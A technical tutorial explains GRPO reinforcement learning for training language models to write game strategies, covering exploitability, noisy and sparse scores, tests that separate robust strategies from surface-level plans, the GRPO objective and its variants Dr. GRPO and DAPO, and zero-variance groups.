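# Training language models to produce game strategies with GRPO when scores are sparse or noisy

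## Games, strategies and scores

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method for training language models. It samples several answers to the same prompt, scores each one, and adjusts the model to make the better-scored answers more likely. It became well known for its use on mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer. The result of a game can also serve as a score, but it is often hard to learn from. It may come only after many decisions, and it may depend more on the cards or the opponent than on the strategy. Another difficulty is that language models write fluently about strategy even when the text has no bearing on the moves.

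Many of the problems that can arise in larger games already arise in rock-paper-scissors. The model receives a prompt requesting a strategy, writes a paragraph of reasoning and ends with three probabilities, one for each move. A program then plays some number of rounds against an opponent, choosing moves with those probabilities, and returns the average result, counting a win as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1.

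### The model as a policy

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. Here the situation is the prompt $x$, the action is the output $y$, and the policy is $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes.

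The *score*, or reward, $r$ is the number that a game, engine or checker gives to one output. Policy-gradient methods turn scores into changes of $\theta$. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reduces the idea to a product of two factors: the direction in parameter space that makes an output more likely, and a number for how good the output was. With a *baseline* $b$, a reference score that the output has to beat, the update is

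$$\Delta\theta \propto (r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Outputs that score above the baseline become more likely, and outputs that score below it become less likely. If four rock-paper-scissors strategies earn 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0 per round, and the baseline is their average of 0.1, the update makes the first strategy more likely and the last two less likely, while the second contributes nothing to the update. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the output leaves the update unchanged on average but makes it vary less from sample to sample. Some methods train a second model to predict the baseline, while GRPO calculates it from the scores of the outputs sampled together.

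### Forms a strategy can take

The smallest model output that can be scored is one move in one position. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on tic-tac-toe this way. The model reads the board, reasons in text and ends with an action in a set format, which a program extracts and plays. At the other extreme, a whole game is scored. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had a model play complete games of Avalon, in which players with hidden loyalties argue and vote, and scored its play in each game as a single episode.

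Many games call for unpredictable play, and in those games a single move reveals little about the strategy behind it. The model can instead write down a probability distribution over actions, as in the rock-paper-scissors example. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, gave a model a table of payoffs and had it return one list of probabilities for each player. Asking a model for a move many times also produces a mix, because its answers are sampled, but that mix is seldom the intended one. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, told six models to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise. None of them reliably produced the stated frequencies without help. Showing a model its own earlier choices did not fix this, but access to a random-number tool made the results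 much better. Choosing a good distribution and sampling from it are therefore separate skills, and a game that scores only the moves tests both at once.

A strategy can also be a written plan ("open with Paper, then copy whatever last beat me") or a program. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models wrote both a prose description and matching code, and revised them between rounds while able to see the opponent's code. In *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026), three models wrote complete strategy programs for both seats of 20 invented card games, and a game engine ran the programs as opponents. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Google DeepMind, 2025) had a model write code for the rules of a game and used a search algorithm to choose moves. Good play in that setup depends partly on the search algorithm, so it is weaker evidence about the model's own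 strategy.

### Nash equilibrium and exploitability

No single move is best in rock-paper-scissors, because an opponent who can foresee a move can beat it. The standard solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. At the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move with probability one third.

*Exploitability* measures how far strategies are from a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the model writes "Rock one half, Paper one quarter, Scissors one quarter". An opponent who sees this should always play Paper, which wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 per round. Researchers usually compute exploitability for a pair of strategies by adding up what each player could gain by switching to a best reply. If both players use the model's strategy, the pair's exploitability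 is 0.5. If both play each move a third of the time, it is zero.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) applied the idea using an adversary that could read a model's move probabilities. If Rock had a 90 percent probability, the adversary played Paper. Over 500 ten-round games, every model with further training to follow instructions became more predictable in some rounds than the models without that training were in any round. Training that concentrates probability on fewer answers can therefore worsen a model's play in games of this type, though the result is not specific to GRPO.

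An equilibrium strategy guards against losses and promises no gains. Equal thirds earns nothing against an opponent who always plays Rock, while always-Paper wins every round. The reverse case matters more for training: against an opponent who plays equal thirds, *every* strategy averages zero, always-Rock included. Scores from such an opponent cannot separate a sound strategy from a foolish one, and whatever differences appear in a short match are luck. The same caution applies when strong models hold their own against perfect play. Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of their card games exactly and found that five leading models broke even against the equilibrium. Yet these models rarely randomised as an equilibrium player would, and the strongest almost always gave the same answer in the same spot. An equilibrium opponent does not punish that habit. (The habit turned out to be cheap in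 these games: by the estimate in the same study, a best-replying opponent would gain only about 0.06 chips per deal against the top models.)

### Where scores come from

A *sparse* score is zero for nearly all outputs or arrives only at the end of a game. A *graded* score distinguishes better outputs from worse ones even when none is fully right. Either kind can be *noisy*, meaning that checker errors, chance or the opponent's play make it differ from the output's true quality. A score that matches the true quality is *exact*.

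| Source of the score | Sparse or graded | Exact or noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Win or loss of a whole game | Sparse | Noisy: chance and the opponent both enter |
| Average margin over many games | Graded | Noisy, less so with more games |
| A game engine's evaluation of a move | Graded | Noisy where the engine misjudges the position |
| Agreement with a reference move | Sparse while matches are rare | Exact as a comparison, noisy as a measure of quality |
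| Exploitability | Graded | Exact in games small enough to solve |

Zhang and colleagues used the simplest of these scores, 1 if the model's side won and 0 otherwise, which they describe as both sparse and noisy. A win in Avalon depends on guessing the hidden roles, persuading the other players and how those players vote, and the final score does not show which of these went well. They also tried narrower scores that reward one of those skills directly, such as a score for correctly naming each player's hidden team.

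If the opponent in the small example plays Rock half the time and each other move a quarter of the time, always-Paper earns 0.25 per round on average and equal thirds earns zero. When each strategy plays a single round, the worse one still comes out strictly ahead a quarter of the time, and an update based on that comparison pushes the model toward the worse strategy. With a hundred rounds each, this happens less than 2 percent of the time. Playing more games therefore helps, but it takes more computing time. Shadarevian and colleagues used less computation to reduce the effect of luck in their tournament, by having each pair of models play every deal twice from the same random seed with the seats exchanged.

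The opponent has a systematic effect on the score, which playing more games does not average out. In the tic-tac-toe experiments of Schmied and colleagues, the same policy, the smallest model before any training, averaged 0.15 against an opponent that moved at random and −0.95 against a strong search program.

Scoring a move by whether it matches a reference move has a different flaw, because many positions have more than one good move and a checker that holds a single answer marks the others wrong. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, could avoid this in their small grid world, where a planner lists every optimal move. In chess, scoring moves with an engine's evaluation similarly gives credit to a near-equal alternative.

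Of the scores in the table, exploitability has the best properties but applies to the fewest games. Nie and colleagues rescale it and subtract it from 1, which gives the model a graded score without showing it the solution. Calculating exploitability requires the full payoff table or a solved game, and the hardest card games in *GENSTRAT* were too large to solve on one machine.

All these scores also depend on a parser. Schmied and colleagues subtracted 5 points whenever their program could not extract a valid action from the text. With a penalty like that, a model can learn a good deal about formatting before it learns anything about the game, so it is worth checking whether an early rise in the average score comes from better play or only from better formatting.

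### Telling a robust strategy from a surface-level plan

A *robust strategy* still does well when the opponents, positions or payoffs differ from those in training. A *surface-level plan* is text that reads like strategy but does not depend on the position, or does not determine the move played. The two need separate tests because a model may play soundly while writing irrelevant prose, or follow its own bad plan exactly.

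The easiest way to test whether a strategy is robust is to try it against a new opponent. A rock-paper-scissors model trained against an opponent who always plays Rock should learn to answer "always Paper", which gets a perfect score but would lose every round to an opponent who always plays Scissors. A score that rises against one fixed opponent can therefore come from a strategy that fails against others. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), a GRPO-trained agent faced a fixed model, GPT-5 nano, in a two-player game called Trust-and-Split. After about 150 training steps, the agent began to exploit that opponent, and the gap in their rewards kept growing. This single run is good evidence that GRPO can find an opponent's weakness, but it doesn't show how well the agent would play against other opponents.

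Telling the model the opponent's strategy makes the test sharper. Shadarevian and colleagues measured how close each model came to the best possible reply to a programmed opponent in five solved card games, on a scale from 0 for the worst reply to 1 for the best. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 1 when the rulebook included the opponent's strategy, and 0.81 and 0.71 when it didn't. Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model in the tournament, scored 0.53 either way, which suggests it made little use of the description.

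Changing a game's payoffs tests whether a model is reciting a memorised strategy. If a win with Rock counts double in rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium probability of Paper rises from one third to one half, and Rock and Scissors fall to a quarter each. A model that still recites "one third each" loses an average of a third of a point per round to an opponent who always plays Rock. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) uses this kind of test to classify models. It alters the payoffs of well-known games so that the familiar behaviour no longer scores well. It counts a model as following the payoffs if at least 70 percent of its decisions fit the new ones, and as following the script if at most 30 percent do. A second version changes only the cover story, which should make no difference to a player who calculates.

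Models have done badly on such tests. Before Nie and colleagues trained it, their 9-billion-parameter model answered textbook games perfectly, but on anonymous payoff tables it found a near-equilibrium in only 34 percent of games with two actions per player, 18 percent with three and 2 percent with five, even counting the best of four attempts. Foster ran a subtler test, using a matching game in which one player, Row, wins more by choosing the same side as the other, Column. Foster raised only Row's prize for a match on the side called Top. In equilibrium, Row's mix must leave Column indifferent between the two sides, and Column's prizes have not changed, so Row should still play Top half the time. At the highest prize, all six models, reasoning before they answered, chose Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies, which an alert opponent could exploit. Human subjects in the original experiment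 made the same error, choosing Top 96 percent of the time.

The equivalent for board games is to change the position. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that lose track of the board and give plausible answers that may be correct for some game in the training data but are wrong for the current one. Moving one piece so that the recommended move becomes illegal or losing exposes this. The order of the options is also worth checking. When the payoffs in Foster's game gave Row no reason to prefer either action, one model picked the first one listed in all 1,440 replies. Its overall frequencies looked like a perfect 50–50 mix only because Foster had alternated the order.

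The simplest way to check whether a model's text determines its move is to hide the move, ask a reader or a program what the text implies, and compare. Schmied and colleagues ran a similar test with a 27-billion-parameter model choosing among buttons with unknown payouts. They asked it to compute a standard rule for balancing exploration against known rewards, and then to act on the result. The model identified the right button in its reasoning 87 percent of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21 percent of the time, and 58 percent of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. The model is small and dates from 2024, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for current systems, but the same test can be used on them.

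A stronger check is to change the reasoning text and see whether the choice changes. Okcu and colleagues took partial reasoning written for one decision in their grid world, inserted it into another, and made the model choose immediately. The choice tended to follow the inserted reasoning, so the text influenced it. But in three failures they examined, the model had chosen a blocked direction even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the direction was blocked.

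When the strategy is a program or a list of probabilities, the engine plays exactly what the model wrote, so this gap cannot arise. The prose around the strategy may still not match it. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the model might recommend unpredictable play but give probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the score would depend only on those probabilities.

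## How GRPO turns a group of scores into a model update

### From PPO to GRPO

A policy-gradient update needs a baseline, and GRPO is mainly a way to get one with less computation. It simplifies an older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network alongside the policy. This network, called the *critic* or value function, takes the prompt and the text so far and predicts the final score. In principle, its predictions can show where an output went wrong. Suppose the critic predicts a score of 0.8 just before a chess move and 0.3 just after. The move then gets an advantage of −0.5, even if the model goes on to win the game.

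Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It replaces the critic's prediction with the average score of the outputs sampled for a question. They dropped the critic partly because it is usually about as large as the policy, so it adds a great deal of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because it has to predict accurately at every token, while normally only the last token receives a score. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 maths questions, sampling 64 outputs per question, and its accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 46.8 to 51.7 percent.

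*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made the method famous a year later. DeepSeek applied GRPO to a base model with 671 billion parameters without first training it on worked examples. A program gave credit for a correct final answer and the right format, and nothing scored the reasoning. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 outputs each. After 10,400 steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, had risen from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. This model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, mixed languages and wrote text that was hard to read, so DeepSeek built the released DeepSeek-R1 with additional rounds of supervised and reinforcement learning.

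The case against PPO rests more on the extra compute it needs than on the quality of its results. *DeepSeek-R1* compares PPO with GRPO on MATH using a smaller model, and the result depended on a PPO setting called λ, which controls how far the advantages rely on the critic's intermediate predictions. At the common default of 0.95, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO. At 1.0, where the advantage is the final score minus the critic's prediction, it came close. DeepSeek's explanation is that partial reasoning is a poor guide to the final score, because the model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier. This applies less to a board game, where the position after each move gives the critic something fairly stable to evaluate, so a critic may be more useful in games than in maths.

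Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) proved in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* that as groups grow, GRPO becomes equivalent to an ideal algorithm that uses the policy's true value function at every iteration. Groups often have only 8 or 16 outputs in practice, though, and the mean of eight scores is a rough estimate of the true value.

### The algorithm and its objective

One round of GRPO has five steps:

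1. Take a prompt $x$ and sample $G$ outputs $y_1, \dots, y_G$ from the current policy. Keep a frozen copy of that policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$.
2. Score each output, which gives $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. Subtract the group's mean score from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The result is the advantage $\hat{A}_i$.
4. Give every token in output $y_i$ the same advantage $\hat{A}_i$.
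5. Adjust the parameters $\theta$ to increase the objective below, in one or more gradient steps, and then sample again from the updated policy.

If $\bar r$ is the group's mean score and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, the advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}.$$

The full objective averages first over the tokens in each output and then over the outputs in the group:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L_1 + \dots + L_G}{G}\right], \qquad L_i = \frac{\ell_{i,1} + \dots + \ell_{i,|y_i|}}{|y_i|}.$$

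Token $t$ of output $i$ contributes

$$\ell_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over prompts and sampled groups, and $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in output $i$. The *probability ratio* $\rho_{i,t}$ compares how likely token $t$ of that output is under the policy being trained and under the frozen copy:

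$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})},$$

where $y_{i,<t}$ is the part of the output before that token. A ratio of 1.1 means that training has made the token 10 percent more likely since the model sampled it.

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest end of the range. This is meant to keep one batch of samples from changing the policy too much. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token that started at probability 0.5 stops contributing to the gradient once its probability rises above 0.6 if it is in a winning strategy, or falls below 0.4 if it is in a losing one. Because the objective takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms, clipping never blocks a correction. For example, if a token from a losing strategy has become much more likely, the full, unclipped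 gradient still lowers its probability.

On the first gradient step after sampling, the two policies are identical, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Shao and colleagues took only one step per batch of samples, so clipping never affected their run. DeepSeek split each batch of 8,192 outputs into 16 parts and took a step on each, so the later steps used samples from a slightly outdated policy.

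The last term is the KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. GRPO estimates the difference at each token as

$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1,$$

with both probabilities taken for the same token in the same context. The estimate is zero when the models agree and positive otherwise. If the policy gives a token half the probability that the reference gives it, for instance, the estimate is about 0.31. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull, and practice varies widely: 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, where DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. The penalty still acts on tokens whose ratio has gone past the upper limit, as *Train Less, Learn More* (2026)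 points out in its derivation of the gradient.

### Eight strategies, one success

Suppose a model writes eight strategies for the same game, and one scores 1 while the other seven score 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The successful strategy gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331, or about +2.65, and each of the others gets about −0.38. The eight advantages add up to zero, as they always do in GRPO.

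If the best strategy scores 0.01 instead of 1, the mean and the standard deviation both shrink a hundredfold, so the advantages do not change.

| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | GRPO advantages | Advantages without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 1, seven 0 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 and −0.38 | +0.875 and −0.125 |
| One 0.01, seven 0 | 0.00125 | 0.00331 | +2.65 and −0.38 | +0.00875 and −0.00125 |

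GRPO therefore treats a trivial difference in scores like a win. If the score is the average result over a hundred rounds of rock-paper-scissors, a difference of 0.01 is one extra win, which could easily be luck. Many implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but adding 0.0001 here would lower the larger advantage only from 2.65 to about 2.57.

The last column of the table shows the results of Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed this variant, which subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. A score of 0.01 then leads to an update a hundred times smaller than a score of 1. This seems right if the score fairly measures how good the strategy is, but less clearly so if the units are arbitrary. A game that pays in thousands of chips would produce far larger updates than the same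 game paying in single chips, unless someone rescales the scores first.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* objects to dividing by the standard deviation because this gives more weight to prompts that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, whose scores have a small standard deviation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, goes further and describes GRPO as putting the most emphasis on these prompts and hardly any on those the model gets right about half the time. That is true of the single odd output in a group, whose advantage is 2.65 when the group splits seven to one, compared with 1 for an output in an even split, but it is not true of the group's update as a whole.

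Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, make this exact for scores of 0 or 1. If $k$ of the $G$ outputs succeed, and we leave out clipping, the KL penalty and the division by length, one GRPO update is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_{+} - \bar{s}_{-}), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

Here $\bar{s}_{+}$ is the average direction in parameter space that makes the successful outputs more likely, $\bar{s}_{-}$ is the same average for the failures, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. Every success has the same advantage and so does every failure, so the sum over outputs splits into two averages, whose coefficients simplify to $\sigma$ and $-\sigma$. If the advantages were not divided by $\sigma$, the factor would be $\sigma^2$.

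In GRPO, the factor is 0.331 for a group with one success in eight and 0.5 for an evenly split group. In Dr. GRPO, the factors are 0.109 and 0.25. Both methods therefore give the most weight to evenly split groups, but a group with one success in eight gets 66 percent of the maximum weight in GRPO and 44 percent in Dr. GRPO. Bay and Yearick calculate that on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems with measured success rates, dividing by the standard deviation raises the share of the update going to very easy and very hard problems from 13.9 to 24.7 percent.

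With large groups, the division makes GRPO maximise $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the success rate $p$, a result that Bay and Yearick credit to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. On this scale, a small gain in a game the model wins 5 percent of the time counts 2.3 times as much as the same gain in a game it wins half the time. This weighting may well suit training on games with rare wins. In a simulated training run with 6,000 artificial prompts, GRPO improved the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled on them.

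*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason for dividing by the standard deviation. It shows that the variance of a prompt's scores limits how sharply that prompt's objective curves, so the division works like an adaptive step size, with larger steps where the objective curves less. In the paper's maths experiments, the division helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model, mostly in the middle of training, but made no statistically significant difference at 7 billion parameters. The proof assumes that one answer scores 1 and all others score 0, so it does not cover the case where the best score is 0.01. The division looks most useful when scores are reliable wins and losses, and most risky when they are small graded differences.

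Subtracting the mean is less controversial, though a small group's mean can be far from the model's true average score. If the model's strategies succeed 5 percent of the time, a group of eight with one success has a mean of 0.125, two and a half times the true rate. Before any division, the success gets an advantage of 0.875 instead of 0.95, and each failure gets −0.125 instead of −0.05. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias without removing it. The practical harm is probably limited, because subtracting the group mean is the same, apart from a constant factor, as comparing each output with the average of the others. Over all groups, that comparison points the update in the right direction on average.

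### Length, clipping and averaging

Dr. GRPO also removes the division by output length, $1/|y_i|$. With the division, if two of the seven failed strategies are 100 and 400 tokens long, both have an advantage of −0.38, but the penalty per token is about 0.0038 for the short one and 0.00095 for the long one. Padding a failed strategy therefore reduces its penalty per token. Among successful outputs, the division favours short ones.

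*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that the division by length partly explains why responses grow steadily during this kind of training, which many people had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. In its experiments, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH questions, GRPO's responses kept getting longer even as the score improved more slowly. Dividing by a constant instead, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, curbed this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter without hurting accuracy. The same problem is likely when training a model to write game plans, where plans may grow longer only because dividing by length reduces the penalty per token on long losing plans.

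*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps the division by the standard deviation but changes other parts of the objective. It sums the loss over all tokens in the group and divides by the group's total token count, so each token counts equally regardless of its output's length. Under the original averaging, the researchers had seen very long outputs full of gibberish and repetition receive little penalty, and they worried that the model learned too little from good long outputs.

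DAPO's change to clipping matters more for games because it concerns rarely tried options. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops the increase, while a token with probability 0.9 has no effective limit and can easily become near-certain. In the early runs that DAPO reports, the outputs in some groups became nearly identical. DAPO therefore sets the upper limit separately, at 1.28 instead of 1.2, and leaves the lower limit at 0.8. The difference compounds over repeated rounds of sampling. If each round raised a rare opening move exactly to the limit, getting from 1 percent to 50 percent would take 22 rounds with the old limit and 16 with the new one.

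DAPO also drops the KL penalty, on the grounds that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from where it started. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* omits it because the penalty was originally used to keep the policy close to text on which a learned reward model was accurate, and a program that checks answers doesn't become less accurate as the policy moves away. The penalty could still be useful in games that call for unpredictable play, by preserving some of the original model's variety.

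| | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | Score minus mean, divided by standard deviation | Score minus mean | As in GRPO |
| Averaging | Within each output, then across outputs | Constant divisor | Over all tokens in the group |
| Range for the ratio | $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ | As in GRPO | 0.8 to 1.28 |
| KL penalty | Yes | No | No |

A 32-billion-parameter model trained with all of DAPO's changes scored 50 percent on the 2024 AIME, against 30 percent with plain GRPO. Little of that gain came from the changes described here. DAPO added its changes one at a time. The higher clipping limit raised accuracy from 36 to 38 percent, and the new averaging raised it from 41 to 42. The largest gain, from 42 to 50, came from replacing groups in which every output had the same score. The rest came from handling outputs that ran over the length limit differently. A different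 order might have divided the credit differently, and the sequence has no separate step for the KL penalty.

### Which parts of the loss are necessary

In *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) instead removed parts of GRPO. They trained three small models on 1,800 grade-school maths problems, using groups of eight outputs. One variant had no clipping or probability ratio. Another set all negative advantages to zero, so the model learned only from above-average outputs. A third also left out clipping and the ratio, but used the raw scores instead of group advantages. The table shows the average accuracy of two of the models, in percent, on five English maths benchmarks.

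| Training | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 19.8 | 32.8 |
| Full GRPO | 25.6 | 37.3 |
| No clipping or ratio | 26.5 | 38.3 |
| Positive advantages only | 17.0 | 35.7 |
| Raw scores | 22.6 | 30.9 |

Removing clipping and the ratio did not hurt performance. The one-point improvement is too small to mean much, but this variant beat GRPO in 17 of 27 comparisons across all benchmarks and models. Removing the negative advantages was much worse for the smaller model. Its outputs shrank to almost nothing within 20 steps, and it finished with a lower score than before training. The larger model did not collapse, but its outputs gradually got shorter. Training on raw scores left the larger model worse than no training. Raw scores in this experiment were never negative, so this variant, like the one without negative advantages, never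 penalized bad answers.

In the eight-strategy example, the seven small negative advantages therefore matter as well as the large positive one, so training a game-playing model only on the games it wins is risky. However, the team used small models and limited outputs to 512 tokens. They also kept the KL penalty in these variants, so the results don't show whether it is necessary.

The finding on clipping conflicts less than it seems to with *DeepSeek-R1*, which calls the clipping range crucial because too narrow a range cuts off the gradient for many tokens and too wide a range can make training unstable. DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10, which is close to not clipping at all. A ratio can't be negative, so the lower limit of −9 never applies, and the upper limit applies only once a token has become eleven times as likely.

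Theory suggests that whether clipping matters depends on how old the samples are. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that when each step is small compared with the clipping range, clipping and the ratio make no difference to the main direction of learning. When an older copy of the policy produced the samples, clipping removes updates that would push the policy further in the direction it has already moved, according to the analysis in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026). Long games take time to play, so a training system may often be learning from games that an older copy played. Clipping could matter more in that case than it did in the experiments of Carrino and colleagues.

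Another criticism is that a mean and a standard deviation discard too much information. *LamPO* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares every pair of outputs in a group and weights each comparison by how probable the two outputs were under the policy. The weights make this different from GRPO, because an unweighted sum of an output's score gaps with the rest of the group equals its score minus the mean, times a constant. LamPO averaged 53.6 percent on four benchmarks with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, against 51.4 for GRPO, but it also used an additional score for overlap with a reference solution. Without that score, it beat GRPO by about three points on the 2024 AIME and matched it on a set of 500 MATH problems. The weighting could be a drawback in games with rare wins, because a winning output gets less credit the less probable it was.

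### One advantage for every token

None of these variants restores credit for individual moves or tokens, which a critic could in principle provide. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive GRPO from the basic policy-gradient theorem and show where this credit is lost. With a single score at the end and a baseline that depends only on the prompt, every token in an output must get the same advantage. If the successful strategy among the eight contains a good idea, a false claim about the rules and a polite introduction, the tokens in all three get an advantage of +2.65.

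Comparing outputs does assign some credit to their individual parts. If all eight strategies begin with the same sentence, the updates to that sentence's probability cancel because the advantages add up to zero. The cancellation is exact only without the division by length, which gives the shared words more weight in short outputs than in long ones. Updates to a false claim that appears as often in losing strategies as in winning ones also tend to cancel over many groups. But this takes a lot of samples, and a harmless mistake that happens to accompany a good idea can persist for a long time. Similarly, if text that reads like a plan appears in outputs that win for other reasons, GRPO reinforces it along with the moves.

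Larger groups help only up to a point. When Mishra and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths, the outputs in a group contributed an effective total of about two independent directions to the gradient, whether the group had two, four or eight outputs. The model still learned faster with larger groups, which they attribute to a better estimate of the difference between good and bad outputs. The extra outputs did not show which part of an output made the difference. Scores given during a game introduce a further error, because the group mean estimates the value of the starting position and not of the later ones.

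*DeepSeekMath* already offered a partial remedy, a second version of GRPO in which a learned scorer rates each reasoning step. The algorithm normalises these ratings across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised ratings from that point on. Tokens in different steps can then receive different advantages without a critic. However, the scorer has to rate unfinished reasoning, which is difficult. A chess engine can evaluate every position, but there is no comparable tool for evaluating a half-written paragraph of strategy.

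## What the model learns when scores are all zero or all equal

With GRPO, a model learns from differences between the scores in a group. If all eight strategies in a group lose, or all eight win, the scores don't differ and the model learns nothing about the game from that group. These *zero-variance groups* are common, and the updates they produce can be harmful.

### Why equal scores give no useful update

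Suppose every rollout in a group scores $c$. The mean is then $c$, so $r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r) = 0$ for every rollout. The standard deviation is zero too, but with the usual small constant added to it, every advantage is exactly zero. In the objective, the advantage multiplies both the clipped and the unclipped ratio, so each token contributes

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\cdot 0,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\cdot 0\big) = 0$$

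whatever the parameters are. A term that is zero for all values of $\theta$ has no gradient. The value of $c$ never enters the argument, so eight wins and eight losses have the same effect.

The KL penalty does not contain the advantage, so it remains. Differentiating it gives each token's contribution to the update, up to the averaging over tokens:

$$\beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta.$$

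If training has halved a token's probability relative to the reference model, the bracket equals 1 and the update raises the probability again; if training has doubled it, the bracket equals −0.5 and the update lowers it. At the start of training the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and zero-variance groups produce no update. Later, these groups pull the policy back towards the reference and can undo what it learned from other groups.

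*What Broke & Why* describes the extreme case, a run on a task far beyond the base model's ability. Every answer failed, so the average score stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. According to the guide, a flat score at the start of a run can also be normal. Whether it is normal or a sign that the task is too hard depends on how likely the model is to succeed at all.

### How often it happens

For a score of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, let $p$ be the model's chance of winning from a given prompt. If the rollouts are independent, all $G$ of them win with probability $p^G$ and all of them lose with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance of a zero-variance group is therefore

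$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

| Chance of winning | $G=4$ | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 20% | 41% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 13% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The formula is symmetric, so a model that wins 95 percent of the time produces as many groups with equal scores as one that wins 5 percent. For games with draws, the formula needs a third term, the probability of a draw to the power $G$. If 90 percent of games end in a draw, at least 43 percent of groups of eight consist entirely of draws.

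Most groups can have equal scores even when the average success rate is good. Suppose a model wins 1 percent of games from half of its starting positions and 99 percent from the other half. It wins half its games overall, but 92 percent of its groups of eight have equal scores. A mix of easy and hard prompts always produces more of these groups than prompts of uniform difficulty with the same average success rate.

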